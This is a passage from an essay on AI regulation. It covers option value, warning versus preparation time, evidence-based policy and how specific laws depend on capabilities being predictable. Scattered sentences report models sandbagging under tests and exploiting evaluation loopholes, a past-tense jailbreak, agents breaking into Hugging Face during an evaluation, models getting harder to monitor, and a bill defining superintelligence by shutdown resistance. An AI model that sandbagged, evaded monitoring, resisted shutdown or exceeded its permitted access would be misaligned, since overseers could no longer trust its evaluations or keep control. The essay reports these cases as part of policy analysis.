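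The gain comes entirely from what the year of testing reveals. If it revealed nothing and the developer published anyway, waiting would be worth only 15 − 10 = 5. So someone who thinks partial-credit metrics will soon show much more about what models can do has more reason to delay the irreversible release of a borderline model by a year.

The same logic can favour waiting before making a law, since laws are also hard to undo. Agencies hire staff, companies build their business around the requirements, and repeal takes political effort that few people want to make. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a danger is real, and a permanent rule costing 30 would prevent harm of 100 if it is. Adopting the rule now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10. Suppose also that a year's research would settle whether the danger is real, but the delay would allow harm of 10 if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.4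 × (100 − 10 − 30) = 24. Waiting is better as long as the harm during that year is below 45.

Option value thus favours whichever choice leaves more room to change course, so it supports regulators on some measures and their critics on others. A reporting requirement that expires after two years is easy to undo, unlike the publication of a model that can help make weapons.

In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich studied harms that accumulate over time, as pollution does, and found that the prospect of better science does not always justify more restraint today. People who expect to know more later also expect to respond better, which can make it reasonable to accept more risk now. Whether this outweighs the reason for restraint depends on people's attitudes to risk. Both considerations apply only if people can still respond when the knowledge arrives.

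### Warning time and preparation time

Precaution is urgent when the warning time may be shorter than the time needed to prepare, and this can happen even when capabilities improve smoothly.

The earlier hypothetical forecast, with a doubling time of 3 to 7 months and a threshold of 40 to 320 hours, put the crossing point 6 to 35 months away. Suppose a rule would take 24 months to draft, pass and put into effect. This is plausible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that major legislation typically takes years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month.

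If the government starts today, the rule takes effect in month 24, which is in time only if the crossing comes in the last 11 months of the 29-month forecast range. To be sure of being ready, the government would have had to start a year and a half ago. If it starts after month 11, the rule is certain to come too late.

The next table gives the chance that a rule is ready in time, assuming for simplicity that the crossing is equally likely at any moment in the range.

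| Time needed to prepare the rule | Start now | Start in 6 months | Start in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 90% | 69% |
| 12 months | 79% | 59% | 38% |
| 24 months | 38% | 17% | 0% |

The table leaves out a benefit of delay, which is that forecasts improve. But even if forecasters could know the exact date six months from now, that would help little with the 24-month rule. There is a 21 per cent chance that the date falls between months 24 and 30, in which case a government that started today would be ready, but one that waited for the forecast would not.

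The problem would exist even without uncertainty. If we knew that the horizon would double exactly every 3 months and that the threshold was exactly 320 hours, we could predict the crossing in month 15, but the rule would still arrive nine months late.

A defender of step 4 can fairly reply that the trend already existed and that someone could have made this forecast nine months ago. But a warning only counts once it persuades the people who must act on it. Ng, making a different point, recalls that many researchers saw GPT-3 as a promising step long before ChatGPT appeared. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, so for about two and a half years specialists could see its promise when most legislators could not.

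The comparison can also favour the critics. If the earliest plausible crossing were 36 months away, a government that needed 24 months could wait a year without losing any safety, and waiting would help it write a better rule. Good forecasts are most useful in this situation, and the metric explanation could help bring it about by making progress visible earlier. Whether it has done so for a given danger is a factual question. Snell and colleagues obtained lead times of at most a year for ordinary benchmarks, and AISI's step count gave about two months for its simulated attack.

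Governments can also shorten the time they need to prepare. In the table, a government that waits six months has a 17 per cent chance of being ready if preparation takes 24 months and a 90 per cent chance if it takes 3. Governments could gain much of that difference by doing some of the work beforehand, such as hiring people who can test models and giving an agency the power to update its standards without a new act of parliament. Anderljung and colleagues ask for processes that allow "rapid iteration to keep pace with the technology". An early law that only shortens later preparation commits a government to less than a law that restricts models today.

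### The case for waiting

The critics' best argument is about how to make good rules, starting with what to target, and it doesn't assume that AI is harmless. A legislature that regulates a capability before anyone has seen it has to guess what it will look like and what it will depend on. The virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 40 per cent of novices with language models to complete the core laboratory tasks, but about 5 per cent did. A rule based on that forecast might have heavily restricted what students can ask about biology, when the main obstacle for novices seems to have been manual skill.

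Bengio and colleagues give another example. Some current rules use thresholds for training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny, because training computation can be measured in advance. Developers have since learned to get better answers by spending more computation each time a model is used, which may make these thresholds less effective.

Early rules also do harm that is much more certain than their benefits. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the danger of stifling innovation, and they observe that nearly all attempts to stop bad uses of AI also hinder good ones. On this view, if capabilities can be forecast, a government can avoid most of this harm by monitoring partial-credit scores, waiting until a danger is reasonably close, and then writing a rule for that specific danger. This would keep its options open, as Arrow and Fisher would recommend for any decision that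 is hard to reverse.

This argument is correct for a capability with a long warning time, a short preparation time and reversible early harms.

For other capabilities, though, foresight is a reason to legislate. Programmers knew decades ahead that computers storing years as two digits could malfunction when the year 2000 began. Companies and governments spent years repairing their systems because they knew the date in advance. The comparison is imperfect, since the programmers knew what would go wrong as well as when, but it shows that being able to predict a danger doesn't by itself justify waiting to act.

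The public also can't monitor scores that companies keep to themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they release, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of its research speed. A critic who wants monitoring in place of regulation therefore has to explain why developers would keep supplying the data, even when the results are bad for business. Some may do so voluntarily, but monitoring those that don't would require a law.

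Someone then has to act on the warning. One proposal is the if-then commitment, in which a developer or government decides beforehand what it will do if a test shows a certain capability. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on the response, which makes this a natural compromise between the two camps. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers have adopted such commitments in their safety frameworks, but that most risk management remains voluntary. The response must also be ready when the test result comes in. A commitment to strengthen security once a model passes a threshold does little good if the stronger security takes a year to build.

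### Grounds that never needed a jump

The capabilities discussed so far are ones that people are looking for and can measure. Much of the precautionary case concerns other problems, which fall fairly neatly under Anderljung and colleagues' three headings.

The claim in the Unexpected Capabilities Problem that dangerous capabilities can arise "unpredictably" rests partly on the jumps in scores, but the claim that they can arise "undetected" does not. Detection has become harder for a reason unrelated to scaling curves. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and in experiments some have performed worse under testing than they could. If a model underperforms in this way, even a smooth curve through its scores would understate its capabilities.

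The Deployment Safety Problem concerns what people do with a model whose abilities are already known. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request, for example in the past tense, got around a model's safety training. Forecasting the model's abilities five years earlier would not have fixed this weakness, although it might have given the developer more time to address it.

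Forecasting would not slow the copying of capabilities either. Anderljung and colleagues report that DeepMind had a language model better than GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. In March 2023, Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 by further training Meta's leaked LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model. A developer who foresees that a model will be dangerous can decide not to publish it, but the model still needs protecting.

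Bengio and colleagues give a reason for regulation that Anderljung and colleagues' three headings don't cover. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither make nor buy it, so developers have too little incentive to prevent it, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. These problems "persist even when evidence is available", and may matter most then. A polluter who can predict how much damage a factory will do still has the same reason to pollute.

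A narrower part of the precautionary case did rely on jumps. It assumes that any new state-of-the-art model might be dangerous, which justifies scrutinising a whole class of models because of what they might turn out to do. If these dangers could be forecast reliably, a regulator could excuse the models that forecasts showed to be safe, and their developers could fairly complain if it refused. Bengio and colleagues still count unpredictability among the unsolved problems, and say that developers cannot always tell what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

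### Acting on thin evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the wider difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't resolve the dilemma.

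One influential response is to insist on evidence before regulating. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said when he vetoed an AI safety bill that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should leave the existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen academics, led by Rishi Bommasani, took a more moderate position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy, and for more research into marginal risk. One of them, Sanmi Koyejo, was also senior author on the paper that proposed the metric explanation.

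Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding evidence can prevent people from gathering it. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing information.

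They list 15 goals of this second kind. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, report on internal and independent risk assessments, monitor models after release and disclose serious incidents. They could also protect employees who report violations. None of these rules depends on knowing which danger will appear, or on whether it will appear suddenly.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers warn companies that engineers' written concerns about a product can be used against the company in court, which discourages people from writing their concerns down. A record of past success can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before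 the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues think this history led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence to those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which called for more research to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, and they note that five of the 17 academics had company ties that the academics' article did not list. (A later version acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them.) But people can ask for evidence in good faith, and their motives don't determine whether a particular rule would work. Casper and colleagues also caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one camp.

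Their claim about the burden on companies is less convincing than the distinction it supports. They call the risk of a registration requirement "practically negligible", because at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. This is plausible for registration alone, but fifteen duties together are more burdensome. They answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome parts, but this doesn't address smaller companies that have promised nothing. They also accept that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but they don't see this as an objection, since lawmakers would then be responding to evidence.

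Some of the critics also use two arguments that fit together awkwardly. Those who draw the five-step inference say that AI's dangers are predictable enough for us to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor reject precaution for nearly the opposite reason. Their book *AI Snake Oil* argues that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI are not meaningful because we have no past data to calibrate them. A person can hold both views by claiming that capabilities are predictable and their consequences are not. But that person can no longer promise that we will see the harm coming, because predicting test scores would not tell us what harm to expect.

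The two sides have moved closer on process rules. By 2025, supporters of evidence-based policy were recommending that governments make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers from around the world, calls on policymakers to establish "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers.

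People who accept the metric explanation have their own reason to want this, because Schaeffer and colleagues could analyse only the published scores of closed models such as PaLM.

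## Which regulations rely on capabilities being unpredictable

The laws, bills and company policies of late 2026 vary a good deal in how much they depend on capabilities being unpredictable. Few of them exist only to guard against surprise. A rule with only that purpose would be unnecessary if the metric explanation were right about everything, because forecasters could then predict dangerous capabilities years ahead by extending performance curves. Most rules also aim to make developers disclose what they know and to give the authorities time to respond.

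### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025). The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A postponement that took effect in July 2026 applies to the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, not to this chapter. In the US Congress, a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would cover developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

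Regulators rely on such a threshold partly because they cannot tell which large models are dangerous, so they have to look at all of them. But the threshold also depends on some predictability, because if ability had no connection with scale, there would be no reason to look harder at large models than at small ones. It makes sense if general ability rises fairly reliably with scale while particular abilities are hard to foresee, which is roughly what the forecasting experiments showed.

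Even then, computation is a crude guide. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, reports that the computation used in training has grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At fourfold growth, a developer goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 20 months, so a government that sets its threshold at the higher number starts scrutinising models about 20 months later. The computation needed for a given ability is also falling. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts improvements in algorithms at around 400 per cent a year. If this means that an ability needs a quarter as much computation each year, one that takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP today will fall below the EU's threshold in six months, even if regulators predicted it perfectly. The California Legislature acknowledges in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller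 companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Ball mainly objects that thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which developers made by training existing models much further. He would regulate companies instead of models, and he prefers competing private certifiers to a central regulator. He still wants rules to concentrate on the frontier, because he thinks society is most likely to be shocked there and least likely to be prepared. His argument therefore relies partly on unpredictability, even though he distrusts conventional regulation.

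### Testing before release

*Certified Safe* describes how an American drug company sold a liquid medicine in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people. Preventing the deaths required no forecast, because a toxicity test would have found the poison, but no law required such a test until Congress passed one the following year.

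The case for testing AI models is similar. Developers can comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). (Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair in its drafting.) Signatories commit to a full assessment of systemic risks before they put a model on the market and to lighter tests throughout the model's life. They may set the trigger points for the lighter tests by time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access.

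Rules that require periodic testing work better if the metric explanation is right. When a capability grows smoothly, the interval between tests limits how much growth testers can miss. If it doubles every four months, it grows by about 19 per cent between monthly tests and eightfold between annual ones. If it could jump, no interval would offer the same protection. Partial-credit metrics also let testers see progress before a model first completes a task.

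Annual reviews look rather slow by this measure, because a framework written for one January's model could by the next January be governing a model with a time horizon eight times as long. Signatories of the Code reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and New York's RAISE Act also requires at least an annual review, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

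A test before release also comes too late to prevent harm a model does while it is still inside the company. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites the incident as one reason for renewed European interest in global rules. The Code's trigger points allow tests during development, so they address this risk better than a single test at the end.

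### Reports and audits

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. One of the law's findings is that reporting helps the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But a government would want the same reports about capabilities it had expected, to check whether the safeguards were working.

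New York's version is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

Both laws refer to "foreseeable" risks, which complicates the critics' case. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the Californian bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to harms such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lawmakers expect developers to take care in proportion to the "foreseeable risks". If the metric explanation is right, more risks are foreseeable, so on an ordinary reading developers are responsible for more of them, including risks from dangerous skills that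 their own measurements showed improving smoothly.

Audits depend even less on capabilities being unpredictable. They exist because a company may give a misleading account of its own product, and it could do the same with a forecast. Legislators disagree about whether audits are worth the trouble. New York dropped third-party audits from the final text of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, has been rewriting the bill to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

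The EU's AI Office sent developers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament, who complain that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify figures such as computation used and test results. Anyone who hopes to govern AI by forecast should want this too, because the forecasts are based on those figures.

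### Forecasts as a legal duty

The Code of Practice already requires developers to forecast. For each systemic risk they divide into tiers, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They must also outline the safeguards each tier would require.

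This duty makes sense only if capabilities are at least partly predictable, and it would be almost unnecessary if everyone could read the dates off a public chart. It also shows that one rule can combine precaution and prediction. In the Code's recital on the precautionary principle, signatories recognise that the principle is important where science can't yet fully assess a risk, and conclude that they should extrapolate from research trends. Extrapolation is a reason to relax precaution in the five-step inference, but in the Code it is one way of being careful.

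Nobody outside the companies can yet judge how good these forecasts are. METR (2025) published a sample framework that developers can use as a template, with a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed combining several companies' estimates into one view of the industry. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it would do less to correct the errors of recent forecasters, because most of them underestimated what models could do.

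### Approval before training or release

*Certified Safe* would go much further than any of these laws. It borrows from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first need a Training Authorization, covering the model's design, its timetable, security measures and estimates of how its capabilities will progress. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed.

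The proposal cites Wei and colleagues, but it treats emergent capabilities as one danger among many. It also argues that competition tempts developers to skimp on safety, that theft is a risk, and that companies know far more about their models than the government does. The metric explanation does not weaken those arguments.

Requiring approval before training is nevertheless awkward whether dangerous abilities are entirely unpredictable or fully predictable. The regulator has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, mostly from the developer's estimates, which would be worthless for deciding which runs to allow if those abilities were truly unpredictable. If they were fully predictable, most developers could show in advance that their models would be harmless, and the regulator would have little reason to make them all apply.

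*Certified Safe* sensibly proposes estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints during training to see how predictable its progress is. A regulator could compare the results at each checkpoint with the developer's forecasts, then test more often after a badly wrong forecast and less often after a run of accurate ones.

Approval before release doesn't require a forecast of a model's capabilities, because the finished model can be tested. Engineers can calculate a lot about how a new aircraft will fly, but the aviation authority still requires proof. An AI regulator would need a complete list of requirements and a reliable experiment for each, and *Certified Safe* counts both among the major obstacles. A smooth performance curve helps with the experiments, but it can't show which dangers belong on the list.

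### Smaller steps and pauses

Of the measures Anderljung and colleagues suggest, limiting the size of scaling steps is the most closely connected to emergence. They list "avoiding large jumps in capabilities between model generations" among the stricter standards that frontier developers might need, and describe such practices as nascent.

In the invented family of models, the score on the ten-token task rises from 2 to 37 per cent when the developer goes straight from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. If a limit made the developer stop at about 32 billion, the developer would see a score of 14 per cent on the way. The stop is useful because the underlying progress is smooth. If an ability arrived all at once, a small step could pass the point where it appears just as a large one does, although the developer would have a narrower range of model sizes to search for the cause.

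Step limits are therefore most useful when progress is smooth and forecasts are poor. A regulator might limit each step to the range over which forecasts have worked, which in Snell and colleagues' tests was roughly two to four times the current computation. If forecasts became reliable for models using a thousand times more computation, the limit would mostly waste time.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of AI superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, such as gain unauthorised access to secured systems or keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

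The condition for ending the pause concerns the government rather than the technology, so its supporters can argue that the state isn't ready. A reliable forecast would help their case if it showed that danger was close, but hurt it if the danger were ten years away. The metric explanation does, however, weaken the 2023 open letter's argument from unpredictability.

The FRONTIER Act would create a narrower power. The US commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Such an order depends on somebody seeing the danger in time, so better prediction makes the power more useful. But the word "imminent" could reduce that benefit. A forecast of a disaster in 12 months is most useful in the first few months, when a court might not consider the risk imminent.

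Neither bill is law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described a lack of comprehensive federal legislation on 2 December. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, under a Republican president.

### What warning the developers' thresholds gave

Developers' own policies are the closest thing to a trial of rules triggered by capability. OpenAI has levels called High and Critical for cyber ability. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in the model's system card, dated 5 February 2026. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out Critical for an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its cyber abilities.

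People who followed these announcements had nearly seven months between the High and Critical designations, but only about three and a half weeks between the first public hint about Astra and the Critical designation. In February, nobody could have known from the High designation how soon Critical would follow, because a threshold shows only how capable a model is when it is assessed.

Seven months is also short compared with the time legislation takes. New York enacted the RAISE Act in 2025, amended it in 2026 and will start enforcing it in January 2027. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical within that period. The first Illinois audits will come at least 16 months after the Critical designation. Seven months might be plenty, though, for a company that has already prepared stricter security.

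OpenAI twice strengthened its safeguards before it was sure they were needed. This is a modest form of precaution, since the company placed the burden of proof on showing that its model was safe. It was also practical, because models were nearing the maximum scores on the hardest tests and certainty would have taken longer.

A voluntary threshold can give excellent warning and still lead to no pause. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition is a real argument for the change, but it is unrelated to whether anyone foresaw the danger. This is a reason to put some thresholds into law, where they would bind rivals as well.

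### Where to set the trigger

If capabilities are predictable, the case is stronger for rules that take effect when a model reaches a measured level of capability. Such rules turn the if-then commitment into law and exempt harmless models. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommends a similar approach, reserving the most rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that pass a set capability threshold.

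The trigger has to leave enough time for the response. If safeguards take 12 months to build and the capability doubles every 4 months, it will grow eightfold during the work, so the trigger should be set at an eighth of the dangerous level. For a danger that begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, that means 20 hours. If the doubling time might be as short as 3 months, the trigger should be 10 hours. In May 2026 METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so a regulator who chose 20 hours could not have been sure when a model reached it. Better tests would fix this, and funding them is one of the more useful things that people who trust the metric explanation could ask of governments.

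The unpredictability of capabilities is a reason to test models routinely, whatever abilities are forecast. A regulatory trigger responds only to abilities that somebody measures, and scores on an inexpensive screening test may stay flat while the ability it targets develops, as MMLU scores did before the tipping point that Du and colleagues found. Broad tests at fixed intervals offer some protection against this, though they also burden the developers of models that turn out to be harmless. Monitoring how people use a model after release also offers some protection. The EU taskforce discussed such monitoring in July 2026 as a complement to earlier tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

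The two designs work well together, and the Code of Practice has parts of both. The tiers determine which safeguards a model needs, and the trigger points prompt further testing even when forecasts give no reason for it.

The table judges each kind of rule on the assumption that the metric explanation is broadly right.

| Kind of rule | Example | Effect of the metric explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
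| Compute threshold | EU AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP | Weakened | Good forecasts would pick out dangerous models more accurately, though computation remains a cheap first filter |
| Testing before release | EU Code of Practice | Made easier | Smooth growth limits what testers can miss between tests, and partial credit shows progress sooner |
| Outside audits | Illinois SB 315 | Unaffected | Companies have the same reasons to shade their results and forecasts |
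| Incident and transparency reports | SB 53, RAISE Act | Unaffected | Governments need to know about expected dangers too |
| Approval before training | *Certified Safe* | Weakened | Developers could show in advance that most models will be harmless |
| Approval before release | *Certified Safe* | Unaffected | The regulator judges a finished model and needs no forecast |
| Limits on scaling steps | Anderljung and colleagues | Weakened | Small steps matter less as forecasts reach further ahead |
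| Duties triggered by measured capability | OpenAI's levels, EU risk tiers | Made easier | Regulators can place the trigger early enough to leave time for preparation |
| Emergency order against one developer | FRONTIER Act | Made easier | Officials are more likely to see the danger in time |
| General pause | Sanders and Casar's bill | Weakened | The argument from surprise loses force, but the argument that governments are unprepared does not |
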